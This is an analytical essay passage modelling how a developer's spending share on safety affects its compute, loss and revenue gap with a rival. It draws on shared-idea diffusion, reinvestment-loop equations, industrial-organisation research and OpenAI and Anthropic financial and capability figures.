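
### Shared ideas and secret ones

Ideas spread when researchers publish papers, change jobs or study a competitor's product. Suppose that a fraction q of the rival's advantage in algorithms reaches the careful developer. The share of effective compute that the careful developer keeps is then

(1 − s)^(1 + (1 − q)r).

With a safety share of 20% and r = 1, this is 64% if the rival keeps everything secret, 72% if half of its advantage spreads, and 80% if all of it does. Sharing can therefore remove the part of the gap that comes from fewer experiments, but not the part that comes from smaller training runs.

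The ideas have to spread quickly to have this effect. If both developers make the same discoveries in the same order, the careful developer finds each one 51 days after its rival, so it learns nothing new from a paper published six months after the rival's discovery. Slow sharing helps more when the two developers have worked on different problems, because each can learn things it would not have found for itself.

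Companies have reasons to keep even basic facts about their progress private. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI hesitated to publish its losses because the record "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Still, Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that smaller, cheaper models have often matched expensive proprietary ones in less than a year.

A major method can take longer to spread. The forum writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), compared how quickly different companies' models had improved on Epoch's capability index. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not change then but roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies gained from the same advance, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that Anthropic reached it about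 a year later.

If so, part of the speed-up that METR attributed mostly to AI systems doing research at Anthropic has an older, more ordinary cause. That would weaken the evidence that automated research is already increasing the leaders' advantage. It would also show that a company can adopt a major method a year late and still recover, because Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI on the index. The data for individual companies are sparse, as nostalgebraist acknowledges, and both explanations could be partly right.

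A developer that comes second can also reach a known capability at lower cost than the leader did. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that the cost of matching an existing capability falls 60-fold each year. In the discussion of that post, one participant thought a 16- to 26-fold fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was reasonable, though perhaps slightly high, and that better algorithms explained only some of it. Even these lower figures far exceed the roughly threefold yearly gain from algorithms in reaching a given loss. But this advantage helps a follower only up to the level the leader has already reached.

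Better training text is one improvement that can spread easily. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on these combinations using at most 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses aren't comparable between models trained on different text. Newer text reduced the compute needed to reach a given score 12-fold, and newer designs reduced it 3.7-fold.

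The gains from better text and better model design were mostly independent. Adding a separate contribution from each explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a developer can generally benefit from a better text collection without copying the model design that came with it. The material was public, so the careful developer could have had all of these gains. It may not have access to the text that leading companies prepare for themselves.

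The gains multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is slower than the estimates for large models, as we would expect from Gundlach and colleagues' results. Patel and Han's largest runs used about 1/60,000 as much compute as Chinchilla. They warn that selecting text carefully may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from both good and bad text. They also think better designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, a benefit that tests on small models cannot measure.

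To find better text, researchers run many experiments, training models on different collections and comparing the results. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could do much of this work. Progress on data could therefore speed up once AI systems run the experiments, but a developer with less compute for experiments would benefit less.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses as a test

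OpenAI's published losses allow a rough test of whether the power law and 14-fold yearly growth can both be right. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a loss of about 0.91 on OpenAI's sample of code. The model that overfeed.news lists as beginning to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, roughly three and a half years later, had a loss of about 0.76. With an α of 0.155 and 14-fold growth, the reducible loss should fall by a third each year, or by 76% over three and a half years. If the floor is 0.5, the loss should have dropped to about 0.60 rather than 0.76.

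Assuming a higher floor does not make the prediction fit. Pachocki expects new capabilities as models reach losses of 0.68 to 0.70, so the floor must be below about 0.68. Even with a floor of 0.68, the predicted loss would be under 0.74. Either the effective compute behind OpenAI's base models (models before reinforcement learning) grew much more slowly than 14-fold a year, or loss on this code falls more slowly with compute than loss on general text does. If the power law and a floor of 0.5 are right, effective compute grew only about 2.3-fold a year on average. A safety share of 20% would then put a developer over three months behind, even with shared algorithms.

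Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that loss began to fall about seven times as fast in February 2026, which the average does not show. The exact size of the change is uncertain. METR's range is four to ten times faster, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

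If AI systems doing research caused the break, OpenAI might be approaching the threshold at which leads grow. If the cause was instead the delayed catch-up that gw proposed, the break would not suggest this. gw points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model finished around March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together. The next large improvement followed five to six months later, which is enough time for another major training run, since outsiders usually estimate that one takes three to four months. gw does not claim to be certain of this explanation, but would accept it unless a better one is found.

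On this account, the power law could have held throughout, and the failure to scale up would have delayed this stage of OpenAI's training by about two years. In the calculation above, a safety share of 20% causes a delay of only 51 days. Differences in how well companies carry out their plans could therefore hide the effect of a safety share in any comparison of real developers.

A change in measurement is a less likely explanation. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the average loss per token can rise even if the model is no worse. But the tokenizer changed with GPT-4o in 2024, which could have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o but does not explain why loss began to fall quickly two years later.

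Anthropic's loss curve, which runs from Claude 1 to recent internal models, helps to separate the explanations (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Only its shape can be compared with OpenAI's, because each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units. According to METR, as reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

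If automated research had sped up the whole field, we would expect both curves to bend at about the same time and by similar amounts. OpenAI's curve bent more sharply, right after a flat stretch, as we would expect from a delayed catch-up. Anthropic's curve bent less, but there may also have been a general speed-up. Catch-up probably explains a large part of OpenAI's bend, but with only two curves, few points and no compute figures, we can't tell how much of the bend each explains.

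### What reinforcement learning adds

Loss also doesn't measure a large part of what companies now spend compute on. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Models trained this way learn to work through a problem at length, check their steps and try another approach. Raschka says the first stage of training gives a model knowledge and the later stages let it use that knowledge.

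*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. They had roughly the same loss after the first stage of training, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Epoch's capability index and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. At the recent pace, a 22-point gain takes more than a year, so two developers with identical losses could be more than a year apart in capability.

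Conversely, Epoch's index and METR's own capability index show no break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's losses. Techkoll reports a possible reason from a METR note of 5 December 2026 by Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich. They suggest that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning, as well as in how well they predict text. OpenAI's models would have improved mainly at using extra output before 2026, and more at predicting text since. Both indices let models write as much as they need, so the indices could have risen steadily throughout. METR calls this a hypothesis, and its notes get less review than its reports.

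An older result from Epoch AI fits the idea. Of the four measures in its study of acceleration, only WeirdML, a set of programming problems, showed no speed-up when reasoning models arrived. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so the model has less opportunity to benefit from extra work. Epoch AI suggests this as one explanation, but it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too few to rule out a speed-up.

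The safety share also reduces the compute the careful developer can spend on reinforcement learning. If the cut is 20% for the first stage, for reinforcement learning and for experiments on both, the developer still makes the same progress as its rival, 51 days later. This holds even if reinforcement learning improves with compute along a completely different curve from the first stage.

But the two developers may not divide their compute in the same way. Kaplan objects to using loss alone to limit the pace of AI development, partly because companies would then have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning. If both developers agreed to stop at a certain loss, the rival would reach it first and could move its spare compute to reinforcement learning and experiments while the careful developer was still working towards it. Their losses would soon be equal, but the rival would still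 have more compute for everything the limit did not cover.

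## When revenue pays for the next round of compute

In the comparison so far, the careful developer and its rival have bought chips at the same rate, whatever they earned. But if revenue pays for chips, a developer with a weaker model earns less and can buy fewer chips for its next model. That model will then be further behind and earn even less. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe this reinvestment loop for both whole economies and single companies in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They consider it self-evident that the loop already operates inside AI companies.

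### The reinvestment equation

The strength of the loop depends on the revenue elasticity, ε, the percentage by which a developer's revenue rises when its capability compute rises by 1%. Suppose both developers have the same ε, spend the same fraction of their revenue on compute and pay the same prices. A round is the time revenue from one model takes to pay for the compute behind the next, perhaps a year. Growing demand for AI, or a better algorithm that both developers use, raises both revenues by the same percentage, so the ratio between them doesn't change.

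With a safety share of 20% and an ε of 0.5, the careful developer starts with 80% of its rival's capability compute. Its revenue is therefore 0.8^0.5, or 89%, of its rival's, so it buys 89% as much compute for the next round. It again spends a fifth on safety, which leaves it with 72% of its rival's capability compute. A round later it has 68%. The figure falls by less each round and settles at 64%.

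For the general case, let the gap be the natural logarithm of the rival's capability compute divided by the careful developer's. It starts at ln(1/(1 − s)), which is 0.223 for a safety share of 20%. In each round, lost revenue produces a gap in total compute that is ε times the present gap, and the safety share then adds another 0.223:

next gap = ln(1/(1 − s)) + ε × present gap.

After n rounds the gap is ln(1/(1 − s)) × (1 + ε + ε² + … + ε^n). If ε is below 1, the sum in brackets approaches 1/(1 − ε), so the gap approaches ln(1/(1 − s)) / (1 − ε), and the careful developer ends up with (1 − s)^(1/(1 − ε)) times its rival's capability compute. If ε is exactly 1, every round adds the same amount to the gap, and if ε is above 1, every round adds more than the one before.

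The next table gives the careful developer's capability compute as a percentage of its rival's, with a safety share of 20%.

| Rounds of reinvestment | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.9 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 72% | 65% | 64% | 61% |
| 2 | 68% | 55% | 51% | 44% |
| 5 | 64% | 35% | 26% | 11% |
| 10 | 64% | 22% | 9% | 0.08% |
| In the end | 64% | 11% | Falls towards zero | Falls towards zero |

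For years, a gap that is approaching a limit can look like one that will keep growing. After two rounds, the careful developer has 55% of its rival's capability compute if ε is 0.9 and 51% if ε is 1, a difference that ordinary business luck could easily hide. With an ε of 0.9, the gap takes about 21 rounds to cover nine-tenths of the distance to its limit.

The time lag follows the same pattern. Suppose a round lasts a year and the rival's effective compute grows 14-fold a year. If ε is 0.5, the lag rises from 31 days to 62 and stops. If ε is 0.9, it eventually levels off at about ten months. If ε is 1, it grows by another 31 days every year, and if ε is 1.2, it reaches ten months within five years and grows faster each year.

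These figures assume that each round's revenue pays for all of that round's compute. If chips last for several rounds, the gap grows more slowly because both developers still have chips they bought when the gap was smaller. For example, if ε is 0.9, the rival's compute doubles each round and half of that compute is new, the careful developer has 52% of its rival's capability compute after five rounds, instead of 35%. Its share still ends up at 11%, because durable chips only delay the effect of lost revenue.

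The loop also limits how much compute a careful developer can spend on safety without falling far behind. To keep at least half of its rival's capability compute in the long run, it could spend at most 29% of its compute on safety if ε is 0.5, but only 6.7% if ε is 0.9.

Other differences in revenue build up in the same way, and they can favour the careful developer. Suppose customers trust its models more, so it earns 10% more than its rival would with an equally capable model. The amount added to the gap each round falls from 0.223 to 0.128, and with an ε of 0.9 the careful developer settles at 28% of its rival's capability compute instead of 11%. A 25% premium would cancel a 20% safety share, and the gap would close completely as long as ε is below 1. Safeguards that annoy customers would widen the gap.

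### When better algorithms are part of the loop

A developer with less revenue also runs fewer experiments. If the developers keep their discoveries secret, the gap in effective compute eventually becomes 1 + r times the gap in capability compute, where r is again the long-run return to research. Customers pay for what a model can do, so revenue responds to the larger gap. If ε counts only the effect of compute with the same algorithms, the equation becomes

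next gap = ln(1/(1 − s)) + ε × (1 + r) × present gap.

The gap now grows without limit if ε exceeds 1/(1 + r). Recent growth rates give a rough estimate of 0.64 for r, which puts that threshold at 0.61. With an ε of 0.5, the ratio of the careful developer's capability compute to its rival's still becomes fixed, but at 29% instead of 64%. If AI systems did all the research, better algorithms would also speed up the search for new ones. The threshold would then fall to 1 − r, or 0.36, and the gap would grow without limit even with an ε of 0.5.

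Cunningham and colleagues derive the same kind of condition using a more general method. They multiply the elasticities along each feedback loop and add up the results. One loop runs from better algorithms to more capable AI researchers and back, another from revenue to training compute and data, and a third from revenue to research compute. If the total exceeds 1, AI progress sustains its own acceleration, even if each loop is below 1 on its own. They study whether progress accelerates, but the same threshold applies to the gap between two developers. Above it, a small difference between otherwise identical developers also keeps growing.

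Their rough calibration covers only the research loop. That loop could sustain an acceleration alone only if each extra point on Epoch's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising. That is about 60% of the required strength, so the loops that run through revenue would have to supply only the other 40%. They left those loops out of the calibration partly because money takes longer to turn into compute. A slow loop can still determine whether the gap has a limit, but its effect would take years to appear.

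### How steeply revenue has to rise

An ε of 1 means that revenue rises in proportion to capability compute. That is a demanding condition, because most measures of capability rise much more slowly than compute does. Reducible loss falls as compute to the power −α, so revenue would have to rise as

(1 / reducible loss)^(1/α),

which is a power of about 6.5 when α is 0.155. On a capability index that rises in a straight line with log compute, revenue would have to grow exponentially, by the same percentage for every extra point. If 14-fold growth in effective compute adds 19 points, the recent yearly gain on Epoch's index, that percentage is about 15%.

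| Improvement in the model | Rise in revenue needed for ε = 1 |
|---|---|
| Reducible loss falls by a tenth | 2-fold |
| Reducible loss halves | 88-fold |
| Capability index rises by 5 points | 2-fold |
| Task horizon doubles, exponent 0.454 | 4.6-fold |
| Task horizon doubles, exponent 0.88 | 2.2-fold |

The value of ε therefore depends on what customers pay for. If they paid in proportion to the length of task a model can complete, ε would equal the exponent of the task horizon, somewhere between 0.454 and 0.88. If they paid in proportion to the success rate on a fixed set of jobs, ε would fall towards zero as models approached a 100% success rate.

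Some economists doubt that revenue rises this steeply. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) models a single company that sells a language model, and assumes that each further gain in quality adds less to what customers will pay. The paper suggests the inverse of reducible loss as one possible measure of quality. If quality is measured that way and sales volume stays the same, ε would have to be below α, which is about 0.155. The careful developer would then keep at least 77% of its rival's capability compute, only slightly less than it would keep without the loop.

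But that company is a monopolist, and the paper acknowledges that competition could change the results. Competition lets customers switch suppliers as well as decide how much a better model is worth to them, and a small difference in quality may be enough to make them switch. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies a marketplace where buyers can change models by editing one line of code. In its basic model of demand, the ratio between the sales of two equally priced AI models grows exponentially with the difference in their capability. If capability rises linearly with log compute, this is exactly the relationship that a constant ε requires. Its steepness depends on how strongly buyers respond to better models, which has to be estimated from market data.

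Competition also changes what ε should measure. Suppose that 1% more compute raises the rival's revenue by 0.5%, and that all of this comes from customers who leave the careful developer, whose revenue falls by 0.5%. The ratio between the two revenues then changes by 1%, so the loop behaves as if ε were 1, even though the rival's accounts alone would suggest 0.5.

This distinction helps resolve an apparent conflict in the literature. *Power Couple?* (2026), a model of AI growth and investment in renewable energy, finds that competition can lower the elasticity of revenue with respect to capability. That result applies when two developers expand together, so each one's improvements partly cancel the other's. Both can gain little revenue from improving at the same pace, even though either would lose a lot by falling behind.

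### Money from investors

Developers also pay for compute with money from investors. Suppose revenue pays for 60% of each developer's compute and investors pay for the rest, regardless of which developer is ahead. A 1% fall in revenue then reduces compute by only 0.6%, so an ε of 1.2 has the same effect as an ε of about 0.72. The careful developer settles at about 45% of its rival's capability compute instead of falling towards zero.

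The careful developer would do better still if both developers received the same sum from investors. If that sum pays for 40% of the rival's compute, it pays for more than 40% of the careful developer's smaller total, and the careful developer settles at 56%. It could never fall below 32%, however high ε was, because investors' money alone would buy it 40% as much compute as the rival has, and it would keep four-fifths of that for capability. This protection weakens if revenue grows faster than investment. If the rival's revenue rose tenfold and investment stayed the same, the share of its compute that investors pay for would drop from 40% to about 6%, and the ε of 1.2 would act like 1.1.

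But investors may take rank into account. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how large cloud companies buy shares in AI developers, which spend much of the money on those companies' computing services. High spending on compute then helps to justify a higher valuation in the next round of investment. If investment rose in proportion to a developer's compute, the strength of the loop would increase by 0.4, from 0.72 to 1.12, which is above the threshold.

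The same arrangement could also help a developer that has fallen behind. The paper groups OpenAI with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google, and treats both developers' models as flagship products of competing cloud businesses. A cloud company that needs a strong model of its own might give its developer more when that developer is behind, which would weaken the loop.

### When compute diverges but loss converges

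A gap in compute can grow without limit without widening the gap in loss. Suppose ε is 1, a round lasts a year, and the rival starts at 10^25 FLOP and increases its effective compute 14-fold a year.

| Years | Careful developer's compute relative to its rival's | Difference in loss | Careful developer's task horizon relative to its rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.0050 | 90% |
| 2 | 51% | 0.0069 | 74% |
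| 5 | 26% | 0.0043 | 54% |
| 10 | 9% | 0.0011 | 33% |

The difference in loss grows for about two years and then shrinks, although the careful developer keeps falling further behind in compute and task horizon. The difference shrinks because the careful developer's effective compute is still growing, as with Gundlach and colleagues' fixed-budget developer. With an ε of 1.2, the careful developer's effective compute would start to shrink after 13 rounds, and the difference in loss would widen again. By then, the careful developer would have about two millionths of its rival's compute and would presumably have left the market.

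If customers cared only about loss, or about anything else that levels off, they would gradually stop paying more for a better model. Then ε would fall, and the compute gap would narrow too. Fogelson and colleagues see the same possibility for leaders and for developers on small budgets, so they consider revenue an especially important measure of AI capability.

A careful developer that is still in business can recover quickly. After five rounds with an ε of 1.2, it has 11% of its rival's capability compute. If ε then drops to 0.5, it reaches 51% within three rounds, because each round's budget depends only on the latest revenue. It never exceeds 80%, since it still spends a fifth of its compute on safety.

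### Why a leader may invest more

The equation assumes that both developers spend the same fraction of their revenue on compute, but a leader may choose a different fraction from a follower. If a developer with 1% more revenue spends 1.2% more on compute, an ε of 0.9 becomes an effective ε of 1.08, and the gap grows without limit. If it spends only 0.8% more, the effective ε is 0.72, and the careful developer's capability compute settles at about 45% of its rival's.

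A standard economic reason to expect the leader to invest more is that it sells more units, so it gains more from the same cut in unit cost. Suppose two companies sell the same product, and its price is $100 minus the total number of units they sell. The leader can make a unit for $20 and the follower for $30. If each chooses its output to maximise its own profit, the leader sells 30 units and earns $900, while the follower sells 20 and earns $400. A $3 cut in unit cost for just one company would add $124 to its profit if it were the leader, but only $84 if it were the follower. The leader is therefore willing to pay nearly 50% more for the same improvement.

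*Investment and market dominance* (Athey and Schmutzler, 2001) shows that in many models of competition the leader invests at least as much as the follower, whether the investment improves products or lowers costs. This holds if a company gains more from investing when it is already ahead, gains less when its competitors are stronger or invest more, and does not pay much more for improvements as the leader than the follower does. The result is clearest for companies that look only at immediate profits or commit to their investment plans in advance.

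*Self-Reinforcing Market Dominance* (Halbheer, Fehr and colleagues, 2008) tested the prediction in a laboratory. Participants played companies that started with low, middling or high production costs and could pay to reduce them. Those who started ahead invested most, and those who started last invested least. The leaders also exceeded the predicted investment by more than the others did, so the gap grew faster than predicted. The pattern held even when part of each investment also benefited competitors. But the experiment covered only one period of investment at a time and, by design, made improvements equally expensive for everyone. It shows that people respond to this incentive but doesn't establish that the incentive outweighs everything else in a real market.

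*A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993) finds that the gap between two competitors tends to move in whichever direction increases their combined payoff. In the example above, the companies earn $1,300 between them. They would earn $1,250 if both had costs of $25, and $1,450 if their costs were $15 and $35. Their combined profits therefore rise as the gap grows, which tends to widen it further. The cost of effort also matters, because two close competitors may spend heavily trying to beat each other, while a company with a secure lead can spend less.

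A company can also strengthen its lead through sales alone, if production becomes cheaper with experience. Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, model two such companies competing on price for a series of buyers. They prove that if the companies care either very little or very much about future profits, the leader is more likely to win the next sale, and its chance of winning rises as its lead grows. They also construct examples between those extremes in which this result fails. An AI developer that learns from how customers use its models might benefit in a similar way, though Cabral and Riordan don't model that case.

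The gap can grow even if neither company can change its budget. In *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, Cabral (2000) considers two companies that each choose between two lines of research. If both choose the same line, they succeed or fail together and the gap stays the same. The follower can catch up only by trying something different, so it chooses the less promising line more often than the leader does and makes less progress on average. Cabral proves this for two lines that are almost equally promising and, in the main result, for a leader that is already far ahead. A careful developer that is far behind might lose more ground in this way.

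### What can favour the follower

Several of these forces can reverse. The first is the cost of improvement. Athey and Schmutzler compare a company that builds on its earlier work with one that must start again with a new technology. If the cost depends only on the level a company wants to reach, the leader has already used up the cheaper improvements, while the follower can still make them. AI development has some of both. A training run from scratch costs the same whatever the developer's last model could do, but the developer's data, software and experience carry over.

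A follower may also spend much less on imitation than the leader spends on extending its lead, as Halbheer and colleagues point out. They note that leadership in commercial jet aircraft has changed hands several times since the Second World War, and that IBM lost its early dominance in personal computers.

Leads can shrink because past investments lose their value. Suppose a leader starts with accumulated investment worth 100 and a follower with 20, half of each total becomes obsolete every year, and the leader adds 10 a year while the follower adds 8. Their totals approach 20 and 16, so the leader's total falls from 5 times the follower's toward 1.25 times, even though the leader invests more than the follower every year.

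Loyal customers can weaken a leader's incentives too. In a model Athey and Schmutzler discuss, customers find it expensive to switch suppliers. A leader with many loyal customers hesitates to cut prices because it would lose revenue from all of them, so the follower wins more of the new customers. Companies that plan far ahead may also behave differently, especially when there are more than two, because each invests partly to influence what the others do later. In Budd and colleagues' simulations, the follower sometimes works harder than the leader even when every other force favours the leader. This can happen because each company's effort depends on how it expects the race to develop, so more than one pattern of effort can sustain itself.

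A developer that is behind may not need to catch up in every field. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models developers that divide their resources between the categories that public rankings score. These developers improve more where they lag, and if returns diminish, their overall performance can converge while each keeps its own strengths. A careful developer could stay competitive in a few fields with much less compute than its rival, provided that customers in those fields pay enough.

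A follower can get more from each dollar than the leader does. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of the field, reports estimates that research spending at the chipmaker AMD was 1.9 times as effective as at Intel, its larger competitor. Without a difference of about that size, the model could not explain how AMD sometimes took the technological lead while investing much less, so the estimate does not show why AMD was more effective. A careful developer with a safety share of 20% would need a smaller advantage. If it got 25% more capability from each unit of compute than its rival did, there would be no gap for the loop to enlarge.

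## What revenue and market data say about the loop

The gap between the two developers grows without limit if ε, the revenue elasticity, is 1 or more. The loop between rivals depends on how much more one developer earns than another, at the same moment, for having a slightly better model. Estimates of ε from company accounts can mislead because the accounts show how fast revenue has grown over the years as compute has grown.

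Suppose compute and revenue both triple every year for the careful developer and its rival. Comparing one year with the next gives an elasticity of 1. But with 20% less capability compute, the careful developer might earn 5% less than its rival or 50% less, and the growth figures would be the same. Comparing the two developers gives an ε of about 0.2 in the first case and about 3 in the second. Growth that both developers share does not change the ratio between them. It affects only the lag, which lengthens if both add chips more slowly.

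### How revenue has grown alongside compute

The simplest figures come from *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), in which OpenAI's finance chief calls the reinvestment loop a "flywheel". OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of compute in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) in those years was $2 billion, $6 billion and more than $20 billion. As Friar states, compute grew 9.5-fold over the two years and revenue about 10-fold. The implied elasticity of revenue with respect to compute is ln 10 / ln 9.5, or 1.02.

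That is almost exactly the threshold, but the figures are too coarse to show which side of it OpenAI was on. If 0.2 gigawatts is rounded from anything between 0.15 and 0.25, and $2 billion from anything between $1.5 billion and $2.5 billion, the elasticity could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.3.

Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than its compute costs. The company updated its prospectus in November 2026, before selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion that quarter, up 382% from a year earlier, according to 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*. In the second quarter, revenue grew 1,368% and compute costs grew 300%, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

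| Company and period | Growth in revenue | Growth in compute | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | 10-fold | 9.5-fold (power) | 1.0 |
| Anthropic, second quarter 2025 to second quarter 2026 | 14.7-fold | 4.0-fold (cost) | 1.9 |
| Anthropic, third quarter 2025 to third quarter 2026 | 12-fold | 4.8-fold (cost) | 1.6 |
| Anthropic, first to second quarter 2026 | 2.4-fold | 1.6-fold (cost) | 1.8 |
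| Anthropic, second to third quarter 2026 | 1.5-fold | 1.8-fold (cost) | 0.7 |

Longer trends give similar results. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that compute spending grew 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. Epoch AI also estimated that revenue grew about 10-fold a year at Anthropic and 3.4-fold at OpenAI, which implies elasticities of revenue with respect to compute spending of about 1.7 and 1.1.

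The elasticity fell from 1.8 to 0.7 between one quarter and the next, so it is not a stable property of the market. Part of the drop comes from prices. Anthropic bought a lot of compute at short notice in the third quarter, which it says costs significantly more than compute under its long contracts, so its spending rose faster than its computing capacity.

OpenAI's figures have the opposite problem, because they are in gigawatts of electricity and newer chips do more calculation with the same power. If calculation per watt improved by 40% a year, to take a round figure, OpenAI's elasticity would be 0.8 instead of 1.0. Also counting improvements in algorithms, at 2.8-fold a year, would reduce it to about 0.5.

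Revenue pays for compute, but compute also brings in revenue. Friar treats revenue as a measure of OpenAI's ability to serve customers, and much of a developer's compute is used to serve them. Adding that kind of compute can raise revenue without improving the model. The ε in the loop concerns only the compute that improves the model, and few companies publish that figure. Epoch AI could separate research compute from other compute at only three companies. Even for Anthropic, published figures conflict. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) gives $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research in the first half of 2026. The sum, $12.1 billion, is more than the $8.9 billion total in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

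A developer can also earn more from the same chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the industry's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. New products can bring in customers without much more compute. Parekh credits Anthropic's growth to Claude Code and Claude Cowork, which apply its models to programming and office work. An elasticity calculated from yearly growth includes all of these effects, so it is a poor guide to what a rival would lose by having 20% less capability compute.

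### Why a small lead can earn a lot

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) why leading performers can earn far more than others who are almost as good. Buyers cannot make up for low quality with quantity, since several mediocre concerts don't add up to one great one. Performers can also reach a larger audience, for example through recordings, at little extra cost.

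In Rosen's model, a purchase also costs the buyer something besides the price, such as time. If each unit of quality z is worth v to the buyer and the other costs come to s, the most the buyer will pay is

price = v × z − s.

Suppose a job done by the rival's model is worth $10 to a customer, who spends $6 of staff time explaining the job and checking the result. The customer will pay up to $4. If the careful developer's model is 5% worse, the job is worth $9.50 and the customer will pay up to $3.50, which is 12.5% less. If the careful developer also sells 12.5% fewer jobs, because the lower price makes expanding less profitable, its revenue is 23% below its rival's.

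To turn this into ε, we need to know how much worse a model gets with less compute. If 20% less compute makes the model 5% worse, ε is 0.6 when only the price changes and 1.2 when sales change too. Rosen's mechanism could therefore raise ε above the threshold even though the difference in quality is small.

AI models fit his assumptions only partly. A customer can sometimes run a weaker model several times and keep the best answer. Serving each extra customer also takes scarce compute, so a leader may have to leave some customers to its rivals. And the effect weakens as models become more valuable. If the job were worth $20 and still took $6 of staff time, a model that was 5% worse would sell for only 7% less.

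#### The Remote Labor Index

Some measures of useful work have risen steeply. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

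If a successful project is worth $100 and checking each attempt costs the customer $20, then under Rosen's formula an attempt by Opus 5.5 is worth about $1 and an attempt by Fable 5.2 about $21. The customer would pay about 21 times as much for Fable, even though it succeeds only twice as often.

We can also estimate how much a 20% safety share would lower a developer's score on this index. If success follows an S-curve through the 2.5% and 41.3% results, and effective compute grew 14-fold a year between them, the careful developer would score about 35% when its rival scored 41.3%. If customers paid only for successes and checking was free, ε would be about 0.75. With the $20 checking cost, it would be about 1.6. By the time the rival succeeded on 90% of projects, ε would be below 0.2 even with the checking cost, because both models would succeed on most projects. A loop driven by this kind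 of work could therefore be strong for a year or two and then fade.

The index is limited as evidence about revenue. The company that makes both Fable and Opus recommends Opus for most coding and knowledge work, even though Opus scores half as high, so price and speed evidently matter to customers too. Fable's score comes from a higher-effort setting, which uses more compute per project. The index also gives no credit for work that a person could quickly repair, so the difference in usefulness may be smaller than the difference in scores.

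### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn relative to each other

To measure ε directly, we would need many pairs of developers that differ only in capability compute. The closest available comparison is between OpenAI and Anthropic, whose relative positions have changed a great deal. The table below uses Epoch AI's capability index for each company's best model at the time. The revenue figures come from Friar, the research firm Sacra, and *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

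| Date | Anthropic's position on the index relative to OpenAI's | Anthropic's annualised revenue | OpenAI's annualised revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 8.4 points behind | $1 billion | $6 billion | 0.17 |
| End of 2025 | 5.1 points behind | $9 billion | Over $20 billion | 0.45 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.8 points ahead | $65 billion | Over $40 billion | 1.6 |

Anthropic gained about 9 points on OpenAI, and its revenue relative to OpenAI's rose nearly tenfold, or about 28% per point. Epoch AI found that the best scores rose by 14 points a year after reasoning models arrived. If effective compute grew 14-fold a year over the same period, an ε of 1 would mean about 21% more revenue per point. The observed 28% implies an ε of roughly 1.3. At the recent pace of 19 points a year, ε would be about 1.8.

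This estimate is above the threshold, but it is very weak evidence. It rests on two companies and three dates. Both the index gap and the revenue ratio moved steadily in Anthropic's favour over those 18 months, so anything else that improved at Anthropic, such as its sales to businesses or its programming tools, would produce the same pattern.

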